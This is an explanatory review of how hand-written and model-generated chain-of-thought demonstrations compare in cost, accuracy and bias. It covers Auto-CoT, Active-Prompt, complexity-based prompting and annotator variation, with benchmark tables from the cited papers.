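# Generated and Hand-Written Chain-of-Thought Demonstrations: Cost, Accuracy and Bias

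## What a reasoning demonstration is and where it can come from

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It can answer questions because the likely continuation of a question is often its answer. The text a person gives the model is the prompt. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting techniques, defines a prompt broadly as any input that guides a model's output. A prompt may contain an instruction, a question, some background, and solved examples of the task.

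The examples in a prompt are demonstrations, which many papers call exemplars or shots. A demonstration can show only a question and its answer, or it can also show the working. Models often do much better on problems that take several steps when the demonstrations include the working. Either a person or the model itself can write the working. Having the model write it saves labour but risks putting the model's mistakes into the examples.

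### Learning from the prompt

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave the use of examples in a prompt the name it has now, in-context learning. Their model, GPT-3, had 175 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The usual way to prepare a model for a new task was fine-tuning, which changes the weights through more training on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead kept the weights fixed and put as many examples as would fit into the prompt, typically 10 to 100. They called this few-shot prompting. With one example it was one-shot, and with only an instruction it was zero-shot. On TriviaQA, a test of quiz questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3 percent zero-shot, 68.0 percent one-shot and 71.2 percent few-shot.

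"Learning" may be too strong a word for this. Schulhoff and colleagues call it misleading because the examples may only specify which task the person wants, and the model may already have the skill from training. A model trained on a great deal of French, for example, does not learn French from two translated words in a prompt. Brown and colleagues left the question open in 2020, and meant their term to apply whether the model learns a new skill from the examples or only recognizes the task. The same question arises for reasoning, where it is far from obvious that a model learns any arithmetic from a worked sum about apples.

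Demonstrations in 2020 mostly paired a question with only an answer, which worked poorly on tasks that need reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added what they called a chain of thought between the two, a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language that lead to the final output. These steps can affect the answer only if they come before it, because a model produces text from left to right and each token depends on the ones before it.

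### One question, three prompts

A sum adapted from Wei and colleagues shows the difference. The bare question is a complete zero-shot prompt:

> A cafeteria has 23 apples. The cooks use 20 for lunch and then buy 6 more. How many apples are there now?

The same question with the step-by-step instruction has five more words and still no demonstration:

> A cafeteria has 23 apples. The cooks use 20 for lunch and then buy 6 more. How many apples are there now? Let's think step by step.

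In the last version a worked demonstration, about something else, comes first:

> Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans with 3 balls in each. How many balls does he have? He starts with 5. Two cans of 3 make 6 more, and 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11.
>
> A cafeteria has 23 apples. The cooks use 20 for lunch and then buy 6 more. How many apples are there now?

The real prompts also include short labels that mark where each question and answer begins. The step-by-step instruction comes after the answer label, so the model continues from it as the start of its own solution. In the illustration that Wei and colleagues print, the model answered 27 to the apple question when the demonstration gave only the answer 11. When the demonstration included the tennis-ball reasoning, the model worked out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. This single example doesn't establish that reasoning demonstrations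 help in general.

Only the last of these prompts contains a demonstration, and it has three parts: the question about Roger, the steps, and the answer 11. The steps alone are the rationale. Usage is untidy here. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, use "reasoning chain" for the rationale and the answer together, while Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Igniting Language Intelligence*, a survey that shares two authors with the earlier paper, treat "reasoning chain" and "rationale" as the same thing. The survey writes a set of *n* demonstrations as

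*E* = (x₁, r₁, y₁), (x₂, r₂, y₂), …, (xₙ, rₙ, yₙ)

where x is a question, r its rationale and y its answer. The model receives *E* followed by a new question x, and continues.

### Where the reasoning comes from

A prompt can get a model to reason step by step in three ways: with demonstrations that people wrote, with an instruction and no demonstration, or with demonstrations that a model wrote. In January 2022, Wei and colleagues published hand-written demonstrations that raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 18 to 57 percent on a test of grade-school word problems. In May, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that large models would also reason without demonstrations if the prompt included "Let's think step by step". In October, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used that instruction to have the model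 write the demonstrations, and reported accuracy that matched or exceeded that of the hand-written ones on ten tests.

The wording of the instruction affects accuracy. Kojima and colleagues tried sixteen wordings on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, with a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had further trained to follow instructions. The model solved 17.7 percent of the problems with no added words, 78.7 percent with "Let's think step by step", 57.5 percent with "Let's think", and 15.5 percent with "Abrakadabra!" Since they compared the wordings on MultiArith itself, the 78.7 percent may slightly overstate how well the best one works. The gain on the grade-school problems, from 10.4 to 40.7 percent, doesn't have this problem and is still large.

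A demonstration is hand-written if a person wrote its rationale, whether that person is the researcher composing the prompt or someone who wrote solutions for a dataset years earlier. It is generated if a language model wrote the rationale, even if a person picked the question. In the 2023 survey's notation, a human rationale is r = f(x), where f stands for writing by hand, and a generated one is sampled from the model given the question x and an instruction p. The survey's formula for demonstrations assumes hand-written rationales. Automatic methods differ only in replacing f with a model, and most of their problems come from that change.

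The two sources also mix in practice. Some methods start from a few hand-written demonstrations and have the model use them to write more.

### Eliciting the reasoning, then extracting the answer

Zero-shot step-by-step prompting, as Kojima and colleagues ran it, takes two passes through the model.

1. The first prompt holds the question and the instruction "Let's think step by step". The model continues with its reasoning. For the cafeteria this might run: there were 23 apples, the cooks used 20, so 3 remained, and 6 more make 9.
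2. The second prompt joins the whole of the first prompt, the reasoning that the model has just written, and a closing phrase for the model to complete. For a sum the phrase is "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is"; for a question with five options it is "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is".

A short script then keeps the first part of the output that matches the expected answer format. If the model writes "probably 375 and 376", the script records 375. Few-shot prompting can omit the second pass because every demonstration ends with a phrase like "The answer is 11", and the model tends to end its own solution the same way.

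In the survey's notation, the first pass samples a rationale r given x and p₁, and the second samples an answer y given x, p₁, r and p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the two added phrases. The second prompt includes the rationale, but the question is still the cafeteria question, so the rationale is part of an unfinished solution to that question and not a demonstration.

A rationale becomes a demonstration only when someone places it, with its question and answer, before a different question. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues did this in October 2022. They picked several questions from the test, usually eight, ran the step-by-step instruction on each, and joined each question, its rationale and the extracted answer into a block. They then put all the blocks before each question they wanted the model to solve.

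The model wrote the solutions and nobody checked them, so some were wrong. In one published example, a restaurant charges $5 for an adult meal and lets children eat free, and a party of 15 people includes 8 children. The model correctly counted 7 adults and reached $35, but then added the 8 children to the 35 dollars and answered $43. Placed before another question, this solution is a wrong demonstration that looks much like a right one, because its steps are fluent and its format is perfect. A method without an answer key cannot distinguish the two by comparing answers.

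### The tests, and what accuracy measures

Most of the comparisons between the two kinds of demonstration rest on a small set of tests.

- GSM8K holds about 8,500 grade-school word problems, each with two to eight steps, that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, commissioned from human writers along with solutions.
- MultiArith is a set of 600 simpler word problems, 100 for each of six pairs of operations such as addition and then subtraction, which Roy and Roth (2016), in *Solving General Arithmetic Word Problems*, collected from a worksheet site under another name.
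- MATH contains 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, published with full solutions.
- CommonsenseQA has 12,247 questions about everyday knowledge, each with five options, that Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, gathered from paid online workers.
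- Coin flip is an artificial puzzle from Wei and colleagues: a coin starts heads up, several named people each flip it or leave it alone, and the model must answer whether it is still heads up.

Accuracy on each benchmark is the percentage of questions for which the model's final answer matches the reference answer. Graders do not assess the reasoning, and they accept equivalent forms of an answer, such as 0.5 and 1/2 on MATH.

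A model can be marked correct despite flawed reasoning, as Cobbe and colleagues noted of some solutions to GSM8K problems. This seems to be uncommon when the answer can be any number. Wei and colleagues read 50 correct solutions from Google's LaMDA model and found that only two were right by coincidence. Flawed reasoning is a bigger concern when there are few possible answers, since random guessing is right about 20 percent of the time on CommonsenseQA and about 50 percent on the coin flip task.

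A model can also reason sensibly and still be marked wrong. Kojima and colleagues give an example from CommonsenseQA that asks where a well-used toy car would probably be found. The model reasoned that the car would be in a child's room and that a child's room is in a house, so it chose "house". The correct answer in the dataset was "child's room". People do not always agree with the dataset's answers either; Talmor and colleagues measured human accuracy at 89 percent.

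The wording used to get the final answer also affects accuracy. Without any step-by-step instruction, the model of Kojima and colleagues got 12.8 percent on coin flip when the closing phrase was "The answer (Yes or No) is" and 53.8 percent when it was "The answer is". The first score is so far below guessing that it probably reflects how the phrase steered the output more than how well the model tracks coins. Details like this can change accuracy by this much regardless of who wrote the demonstrations, so a fair comparison has to hold them fixed.

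A one-point lead in accuracy for either kind of demonstration could also be due to chance. Kojima and colleagues used 1,221 questions from CommonsenseQA, and if a model gets about three quarters of them right, its measured accuracy has a sampling error of roughly 1.2 percentage points.

### Effort, accuracy and bias

The first argument for generated demonstrations was that they save effort. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argued that writing demonstrations by hand takes considerable work, on both the questions and the reasoning, and that each new kind of task needs new ones, because arithmetic and commonsense call for different examples. Writing eight worked sums takes little labour, but writing eight examples for every task may take much more in subjects where only a specialist can write a correct solution. How much a generated set saves depends on how much checking it needs and what the extra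 model runs cost.

Comparing accuracy means testing whether the same model answers new questions as well with demonstrations it generated as with ones a person wrote, using the same test and number of examples. The result could easily differ between a 2022 model, which got a fifth of MultiArith wrong with the step-by-step instruction, and a later one that rarely makes mistakes on such problems. A strong enough model might also gain nothing from either kind of demonstration.

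Bias is harder to capture in a single percentage. The correct option in a set of demonstrations might always be (A), or the people in the examples might all fit a stereotype, and a model could learn either pattern along with the reasoning. Both hand-written and generated demonstrations can contain such patterns by accident. A comparison needs to cover how often each source introduces them, how much they change the model's answers, and whether the model's written reasoning shows any sign of the change.

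## Demonstrations written by people

Most comparisons of generated and hand-written demonstrations use the same human baseline, a handful of examples that Wei and colleagues at Google wrote for their 2022 paper. Fu, Peng and colleagues pointed out in *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning* (2022) that most follow-up work reused these examples.

### The eight arithmetic examples

Most arithmetic tests at the time had no training questions to use as demonstrations, so Wei and colleagues wrote eight word problems and solved them in short sentences. The problems are easy, and none needs more than two or three calculations. One asks how many trees workers planted if a grove had 15 trees and now has 21. Another asks how much of her $23 Olivia has left after buying five bagels at $3 each. The researchers did not try several versions of the set and keep the best.

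They used the same eight demonstrations for GSM8K and for three other collections of word problems: SVAMP (1,000 problems of varied structure), ASDiv (2,096 problems) and MAWPS (a repository that includes MultiArith). AQuA's algebra questions are multiple-choice, so for that collection they instead used four questions with solutions from its training data. They wrote separate sets for commonsense and symbolic tasks, such as seven demonstrations for CommonsenseQA and eight for coin flip.

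In the best-known result, PaLM scored 57 percent on GSM8K with chain-of-thought demonstrations, up from 18 percent with answer-only demonstrations. The previous record was 55 percent, which Cobbe and colleagues reached by fine-tuning GPT-3 and training a second model to check its solutions. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a relative of GPT-3 trained on program code, rose from 19.7 to 63.1 percent. Small models got worse. For example, a GPT model with 6.7 billion parameters fell from 4.0 to 2.4 percent, because models of that size tended to write fluent but illogical steps. All of these are 2022 models, and today's strongest models may not need demonstrations for such problems.

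### Three people, the same questions

Wei and colleagues also tested how much the gain depended on who wrote the reasoning. Annotator A, one of the authors, had written the original set. Two more co-authors, Annotators B and C, wrote their own reasoning for the same questions, with no instructions beyond writing out the steps that lead to the answer. A then wrote a second, more concise version. Finally, the team drew three random sets of eight from GSM8K's training data, where paid workers had written the solutions. They ran each set on LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, in five different orders and averaged the scores (percent correct):

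| Demonstrations | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 6.5 | 29.5 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| Annotator A | 14.3 | 36.7 | 46.6 | 57.9 |
| Annotator B | 15.5 | 35.2 | 46.5 | 58.2 |
| Annotator C | 17.6 | 37.5 | 48.7 | 60.1 |
| Annotator A, concise | 11.1 | 38.7 | 48.0 | 59.6 |
| GSM8K workers, set 1 | 12.6 | 32.8 | 44.1 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K workers, set 2 | 12.7 | 34.8 | 46.9 | 60.9 |
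| GSM8K workers, set 3 | 12.6 | 35.6 | 44.4 | 54.2 |

Every set with reasoning beat the answers-only prompt on every test, which supports the researchers' conclusion that the method doesn't depend on one person's style. The size of the gain still varies with style. On GSM8K, the concise set added 4.6 points and C's set added 11.1.

C's solutions often spell out more steps. In a problem about Christmas presents, A adds four new toys to Shawn's five in one sum, while C adds the two from his mother and then the two from his father. The extra steps might help on GSM8K, whose problems take up to eight steps. That would fit with A's concise version reducing accuracy there but raising it slightly on the three easier tests. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of the extra steps from that of other differences in wording.

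Scores varied more between annotators on the tasks outside arithmetic, which were working out dates, judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible, planning a robot's actions, joining the last letters of two names, and solving the coin flip puzzle. The robot scores come from PaLM and the rest from LaMDA.

| Task | Answers only | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
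| Dates | 21.5 | 26.8 | 27.4 | 25.5 |
| Sports | 59.5 | 85.8 | 75.4 | 81.1 |
| Robot planning | 80.8 | 91.7 | 88.3 | 85.0 |
| Last letters | 5.8 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 68.1 |
| Coin flip | 49.0 | 99.6 | 77.5 | 71.4 |

On coin flip, the model solved nearly every problem with A's demonstrations but got more than a quarter wrong with C's, a gap of 28.2 points. If a model scored 90 percent with coin flip demonstrations it had written itself, it would beat two of the three human sets and lose to the other by almost ten points. Whether generated or hand-written demonstrations came out ahead would then depend on which colleague had written the baseline.

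In preliminary trials, Wei and colleagues tried to write prompts that would get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two co-authors failed despite their best attempts, but a third wrote a chain of thought that solved the task perfectly.

Different wordings can change the score even when the questions stay fixed and every solution is right. In *Explanation Selection Using Unlabeled Data for Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Ye and Durrett (2023) started with crowdworkers' explanations for a set of questions, had a model write alternatives, and kept only those that reached the correct answer. They then tried 16 random combinations. Accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 57.7 to 66.0 percent, and the crowdworkers' set scored 61.9, almost exactly the average. On e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy ranged from 60.3 to 80.1 percent. Most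 of these variants came from a model, so the spread is evidence about wording, not about differences between people. Still, it leaves little reason to assume that any one human version is the best a person could write.

### Order and number

Wei and colleagues found that the order of the demonstrations mattered little on LaMDA for the arithmetic tests. With A's set, the standard deviation across the five orders was 0.4 points on GSM8K and at most 1.5 on the other arithmetic tests. On coin flip, it was 0.3 with A's reasoning but 7.9 with B's and 11.1 with C's. The researchers think this is probably because several examples in a row with the same answer push the model toward that answer, a known problem when there are only a few possible answers. A's reasoning seems to have prevented this.

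Order may matter more on other models. Shum, Diao and Zhang (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data*, shuffled the same eight arithmetic demonstrations ten times on a GPT-3 model. The worst order scored 59.8 percent on GSM8K, compared with the 63.1 percent Wei and colleagues had reported. Shum and colleagues treat 63.1 as an average, but it came from a single order. The worst of ten orders also exaggerates the typical effect, which is probably closer to a point or two.

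The input limit of 1,024 tokens restricted Wei and colleagues to eight demonstrations in their main experiments. When they varied the number on LaMDA for five tasks, chain-of-thought prompts generally kept their advantage over answer-only prompts. Doubling the answer-only examples from 8 to 16 did not close the gap.

### Choosing questions with longer solutions

All these tests used questions with little selection, except that the GSM8K sets were limited to solutions of at most two steps, to match the eight made-up problems. Fu and colleagues instead proposed complexity-based prompting, which uses the eight training examples whose solutions have the most steps, counting each line as a step. On GSM8K these averaged 9.0 steps, against 3.4 in the set by Wei and colleagues and 2.8 in a random draw. People had already written the GSM8K solutions, so nobody had to write new ones. Where a dataset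 has no solutions, the method picks the longest questions and a person solves only those.

With code-davinci-002 giving one answer per question, the scores were:

| Demonstrations | GSM8K | MultiArith | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight made-up problems | 61.0 | 95.8 | 29.3 |
| Random training examples | 60.4 | 97.3 | 40.5 |
| Examples with the most steps | 66.6 | 95.8 | 47.3 |

MathQA is another set of maths problems, with noisier human solutions. Complex examples gained 18 points there, but random MathQA examples gained 11, so most of the gain probably comes from showing the model the right kind of question. The 5.6-point gain on GSM8K is better evidence for complexity, because random GSM8K examples did no better than the made-up ones.

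A prompt with longer solutions also contains more text and more steps in total, and either could explain the gain. Fu and colleagues tested both explanations on 200 held-out GSM8K questions. Eight examples of nine steps each scored 58.5 percent, while 24 examples of three steps each, also 72 steps in total, scored 51 percent. The prompt with the most characters scored 57 percent, only three questions fewer than the nine-step prompt. The same comparison by length on MathQA gave a much clearer difference, 31 percent against 42.5.

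The prompt's format mattered nearly as much as the choice of examples. On those held-out questions, switching to the complex examples added 5.5 points, and changing the label "Q:" to "Question:" added another 4.0.

Complex examples may also hurt on easy questions. Fu and colleagues give conflicting accounts, reporting clearer gains on questions with fewer steps in their text but an advantage for simple prompts on simple GSM8K questions in the caption of the matching figure. Shum and colleagues found that nine-step examples helped with hard GSM8K questions but did poorly on simple ones, and that a mixture beat a set of only complex examples. In later tests, gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind the early ChatGPT, scored higher with complex examples than with the eight made-up problems on GSM8K (76.3 percent against 74.2) but lower on the easier SVAMP (79.9 against 83.8). Complex examples also did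 not help a model of 11 billion parameters, which scored 21.0 percent on GSM8K with either complex or random examples.

### Annotating the questions the model is unsure of

The gpt-3.5-turbo figures come from Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Active Prompting with Chain-of-Thought for Large Language Models*. Their method, Active-Prompt, spends the annotator's time on the questions that the model finds uncertain. It works in four stages:

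1. The model answers each of up to 1,000 training questions ten times, with some randomness in its output.
2. A script scores how much the ten answers differ and ranks the questions.
3. A person writes the reasoning and the correct answer for the most uncertain questions, eight of them for GSM8K.
4. These replace the original demonstrations for every test question.

The simplest score is disagreement, the number of distinct answers divided by ten. It works badly for yes-or-no questions, because a nine-to-one split and a five-to-five split both score 0.2. Entropy distinguishes the two splits, at about 0.33 for the first and 0.69 for the second. It is −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of the ten answers that each distinct answer received.

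Asking the model to rate its own confidence didn't work. In one example, the model had to calculate how many years a tyre lasts. It divided the wrong way round, got 0.0139 years instead of 6, and rated its answer "very confident".

To separate the effect of choosing questions from that of writing the reasoning, Diao and colleagues had the same annotator, a co-author who did no trial and error, also write reasoning for randomly chosen questions. For each test question the model then produced 40 solutions, and the most common answer counted as its final answer. On GSM8K, code-davinci-002 scored 78.0 percent with the demonstrations by Wei and colleagues, 78.6 with the random questions, 82.2 with questions chosen by disagreement and 83.4 with questions chosen by entropy. Nearly all the gain on this model came from the choice of questions. On the weaker text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model trained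 to follow instructions, the corresponding scores were 58.2, 63.9, 73.2 and 71.1, so even the random questions helped. Averaged over eight tests, the advantage of disagreement over random choice was 3.1 points on the weaker model and 1.5 on the stronger. This is a useful gain from the same amount of writing, but the 10,000 extra answers add to the cost.

Active-Prompt's demonstrations are long, about 160 words on average, but length alone apparently doesn't explain the gain. When Diao and colleagues extended the original eight rationales to about 155 words each, gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.2 to 69.4 percent, compared with 77.1 percent for Active-Prompt. Longer solutions seem to help when the problem needs them, but padding seems to lower accuracy.

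Accuracy depended on who wrote the reasoning, even when the questions stayed the same. For the selected GSM8K questions, reasoning written by the team's own annotator, a researcher who knew chain-of-thought prompting well, gave 82.2 percent accuracy. Replacing it with the dataset's own solutions, which paid workers had written, raised accuracy to 84.0 percent.

### Which hand-written set to compare with

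These differences are large enough to affect how generated demonstrations compare with hand-written ones. On GSM8K, with code-davinci-002 and one answer per question, the generated demonstrations of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues scored 62.8 percent, about the same as the original hand-written set at 63.1 but 4.2 points below Active-Prompt at 67.0. Neither comparison shows whether people or models write better reasoning, because the demonstrations differ in their questions as well as their writers.

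A fairer test keeps the questions the same and changes only who writes the explanations. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, did this with prompts of six demonstrations on GPT-4o-mini and three open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Two of their datasets, e-SNLI and ECQA (a version of CommonsenseQA), have human-written explanations. They chose the questions in five ways, once at random and four times by automatic scores of how well a model's own explanation matched its behaviour. On e-SNLI the human explanations came first all five times. On ECQA the result depended on which questions were in the prompt, with human explanations coming first twice and explanations written by a separate OpenAI model coming first the other three times.

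Accuracy also varied more with the human explanations. With randomly chosen questions, its standard deviation across five runs was 2.9 points on ECQA and 3.8 on e-SNLI, compared with 0.4 and 0.9 for explanations by GPT-4o-mini.

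## Having the model write the demonstrations

Zhang and colleagues designed Auto-CoT for someone who has a set of questions but no answers, solved examples or training data. Earlier researchers had models write rationales but kept only those that ended in a known correct answer. Without known answers, Auto-CoT can't filter this way, so some of the model's mistakes end up in the prompt. Most of its design is an attempt to keep those mistakes few and harmless.

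### Why similar questions failed

An obvious way to choose demonstrations is to look for questions that resemble the one the model has to answer. Researchers already did this with correctly labelled examples, and Zhang and colleagues tried it first. They passed every question through Sentence-BERT, a model that turns a sentence into a vector (a list of numbers) so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. The similarity of two questions with vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

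cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A value near 1 means that the two vectors point in almost the same direction. For each question in MultiArith, the researchers took the eight most similar of the other 599 questions. They had GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) solve these with the step-by-step instruction and put the eight solutions into the prompt. For comparison, they also drew eight questions at random.

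The random questions worked better. The model scored 78.7 percent with the instruction alone, 82.8 with similar demonstrations and 86.2 with random ones. All three scores were below the 91.7 percent it reached with the hand-written set.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues looked at the 128 questions, out of 600, that the model got wrong with the instruction alone. It still got 33 of these wrong (25.8 percent) with random demonstrations and 60 (46.9 percent) with similar ones. The researchers called this effect misleading by similarity. A question that resembles a hard question is probably hard for the same reason, so the model is likely to have solved it wrongly in the same way. Its wrong solution then serves as an example for the new question.

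The overall scores also imply that random demonstrations led the model to answer incorrectly about 50 of the 472 questions it had solved without help, and similar demonstrations about 43. Similar demonstrations therefore changed the outcome less often in both directions, as one would expect if they mostly repeat what the model would have done anyway.

One published case shows the copying. A chef needs to cook 15 potatoes, has already cooked 8, and takes 9 minutes over each. How long will the rest take? Seven potatoes remain, so the answer is 63 minutes. Two of the retrieved demonstrations were about the same chef with other numbers:

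- With 9 potatoes, 7 of them cooked and 3 minutes each, the model added the time for the cooked potatoes to the time for the others. It also got the sum wrong, writing 7 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 21. The rest would take 6 minutes.
- With 13 potatoes, 5 of them cooked and 6 minutes each, the model correctly found that the remaining 8 would take 48 minutes. It then added the 30 minutes already spent and answered 78.

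After these demonstrations, the model answered the test question in the same way, treating "the rest" as the whole batch and calculating 8 × 9 + 7 × 9 = 135 minutes.

With random demonstrations, the model answered 63. Zhang and colleagues print two of these demonstrations. One is the restaurant bill that came to $43. In the other, Wendy uploads 79 pictures, puts 44 in one album and divides the rest among 5 others. The model's solution gives (79 − 44)/5 = 15 pictures per album, and the paper marks it with a tick, but the correct answer is 7. The tick may be a marking error, or the 15 a misprint. If the model did produce the 15, both printed random demonstrations are wrong and the model still solved the chef problem with them in its prompt, which makes the case for dissimilar questions a little stronger than the paper suggests. The Wendy solution also interprets "the rest" correctly and goes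 wrong only in the division, so it would not mislead the model about the potatoes.

If wrong solutions cause the problem, similar questions should do no harm when their solutions are right. Zhang and colleagues tested this on GSM8K and AQuA, whose training questions come with human-written solutions. On GSM8K, accuracy was 48.0 percent with similar questions, 47.6 with random ones and 46.9 with the usual hand-written set. On AQuA, the figures were 39.7, 36.2 and 35.8. The harm disappeared, but the evidence that similarity helps is weak, since the lead over random questions was only 0.4 points on GSM8K and 3.5 points on AQuA, or about nine of AQuA's 254 questions. Both tests also differ from MultiArith, so the experiment changed the questions as well as the quality of the solutions. Wrong solutions may not be the only cause, since Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, found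 that similar questions hurt on reasoning tasks even with the datasets' own solutions.

### Where the mistakes gather

The potato errors suggested that the model fails on whole types of question. To test this, Zhang and colleagues sorted the 600 MultiArith questions into eight clusters with k-means. This algorithm starts with k provisional centres, assigns each question's vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. The model got 52.3 percent of the questions wrong in one cluster, against 21.3 percent overall. Errors were also concentrated in particular clusters on other datasets and with other numbers of clusters.

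A prompt with one question from each cluster can therefore contain only a few questions of the troublesome type. If every error fell in a single cluster, at most one demonstration in eight would be wrong. Zhang and colleagues say that on this assumption the chance of getting all eight right is above 87.5 percent, but 87.5 percent, or 7/8, is the smallest share of demonstrations that would be right. With a 52.3 percent error rate in the bad cluster, a random pick from it would be right 47.7 percent of the time, so the chance of getting all eight right is at most 47.7 percent.

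### From a set of questions to a prompt

Auto-CoT turns this idea into a procedure:

1. Sentence-BERT encodes every question in the set as a vector.
2. K-means divides the questions into k clusters, where k is the number of demonstrations wanted. This is eight for most tests, seven for CommonsenseQA, six for StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need unstated steps) and four for AQuA and last letters.
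3. A script sorts the questions in each cluster by their distance from the centre, nearest first.
4. The model solves the nearest question with "Let's think step by step", which gives a rationale and an extracted answer.
5. The script keeps the result if the question has at most 60 tokens and the rationale at most five steps, which it counts by line breaks. Otherwise it goes back to step 4 with the next nearest question.
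6. The script joins the k demonstrations into one block and puts the same block before every test question, followed by "Let's think step by step" again.

The length limits keep the demonstrations simple, like the hand-written ones. They also screen out mistakes, because wrong solutions often come with long questions and rationales.

The distance rule in step 3 also affects accuracy. On MultiArith, using only demonstrations with correct answers, accuracy was 93.7 percent with the questions nearest the cluster centres, 89.2 with random questions from each cluster and 88.7 with the farthest ones. The 1.7-point gap between 93.7 and Auto-CoT's ordinary score of 92.0 is a rough estimate of how much the remaining mistakes in its demonstrations lower accuracy on this test.

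For arithmetic tests with numerical answers, the script also requires that the answer not be empty and that it appear in the rationale. Zhang and colleagues added this rule after an experiment with the hand-written set, which scored 91.7 percent intact. When they shuffled the questions among the demonstrations, so that each solution followed the wrong question, accuracy fell to 73.8 percent. Shuffling the rationales reduced it to 43.8 percent, and shuffling the answers to 17.0 percent. An answer that doesn't follow from its reasoning seems to reduce accuracy far more than a solution attached to the wrong question.

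Models produce such mismatches on their own. One generated solution answers a question about how many pastries Wendy sold if she baked 4 cupcakes and 29 cookies and took 24 home. The rationale sets up the right equation but never solves it, and ends with "The answer is 29" instead of 9. With this demonstration in the prompt, the model answered a question about potatoes with 72 minutes when the correct answer was 48. The rule is loose, though, because 29 does appear in the rationale, as the number of cookies.

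### What gets past the rules

Zhang and colleagues built the demonstrations three times with the rules and three times without. With the rules, the average number of wrong rationales out of eight fell from 1.3 to 0.3 on MultiArith, from 3.0 to 1.7 on GSM8K, from 3.3 to 0.7 on SVAMP, and from 5.0 to 1.7 on AddSub, a set of simple addition and subtraction problems. The rules helped little on commonsense questions. The average went from 3.3 to 2.7 out of seven on CommonsenseQA and stayed at 2.3 out of six on StrategyQA, presumably because a wrong guess about everyday life takes no more words than a right one. The paper reports an error rate below 20 percent on seven of the ten tests, but by its own counts only five are below 20 percent, with GSM8K and AddSub just above it at about 21.

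The published prompts contain some of these mistakes. A GSM8K demonstration asks how many customers Sloane counted on the third day, given 100 on the first day, 150 on the second and 500 over all three. The model answered 500, but the correct answer is 250. In a demonstration for SingleEq, another set of easy word problems, four people have 96 baseball cards each and the question asks how many dozen they have in all. The model divided 96 by 12 and answered 8 instead of 32, because it didn't multiply by four. An AQuA demonstration asks how much money John has. The model calculated 100 rupees, which isn't among the options, and then chose 26. The correct answer is 60. A person reading the prompts for ten minutes would have caught all three mistakes.

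### Wrong demonstrations on purpose

On MultiArith, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of wrong demonstrations from 12.5 to 50 percent, or one to four in a prompt of eight. They compared Auto-CoT's diverse set with demonstrations drawn at random from the test question's own cluster. The mistakes affected the diverse set less, and its accuracy didn't fall significantly even when half of its demonstrations were wrong.

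This fits the potato case, where mistakes transferred only between questions of the same type. But it is a single test of easy arithmetic, and a model that already solves 79 percent of the problems unaided needs to rely less on its examples. Shuffling the answers, by contrast, reduced accuracy to 17 percent. The difference is probably that a typical wrong demonstration still shows steps that lead to its answer, even if one of them is mistaken.

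### Questions that arrive in batches

Auto-CoT needs the whole set of questions before it can form clusters, but in practice questions often arrive a few at a time. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried a version that collects examples as it runs. The model solves the first batch with the step-by-step instruction alone, and the script stores the questions with their solutions. For each later batch, the script builds demonstrations from the store in the usual way, the model uses them to solve the new questions, and the script adds the results to the store.

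They tested this on MultiArith in batches of 30. The first batch scored the same as zero-shot prompting because there were no earlier solutions to use as demonstrations. From the second batch on, accuracy was comparable to that of the hand-written set, though each question in a batch is worth 3.3 points, so this comparison is coarse. Still, 30 unchecked solutions were apparently enough for most of the benefit of demonstrations.

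### Accuracy on ten tests

The main comparison covers ten tests with text-davinci-002 (percent correct):

| Test | Questions | Instruction only | Answer-only demonstrations | Hand-written reasoning | Auto-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 600 | 78.7 | 33.8 | 91.7 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 40.7 | 15.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 |
| AddSub | 395 | 74.7 | 83.3 | 81.3 | 84.8 |
| AQuA | 254 | 33.5 | 24.8 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
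| SingleEq | 508 | 78.7 | 82.7 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| SVAMP | 1,000 | 63.7 | 65.7 | 68.9 | 69.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 64.6 | 79.5 | 73.5 | 74.4 |
| StrategyQA | 2,290 | 54.8 | 65.9 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| Last letters | 500 | 57.6 | 0.2 | 59.0 | 59.7 |
| Coin flip | 500 | 91.4 | 57.2 | 97.2 | 99.9 |

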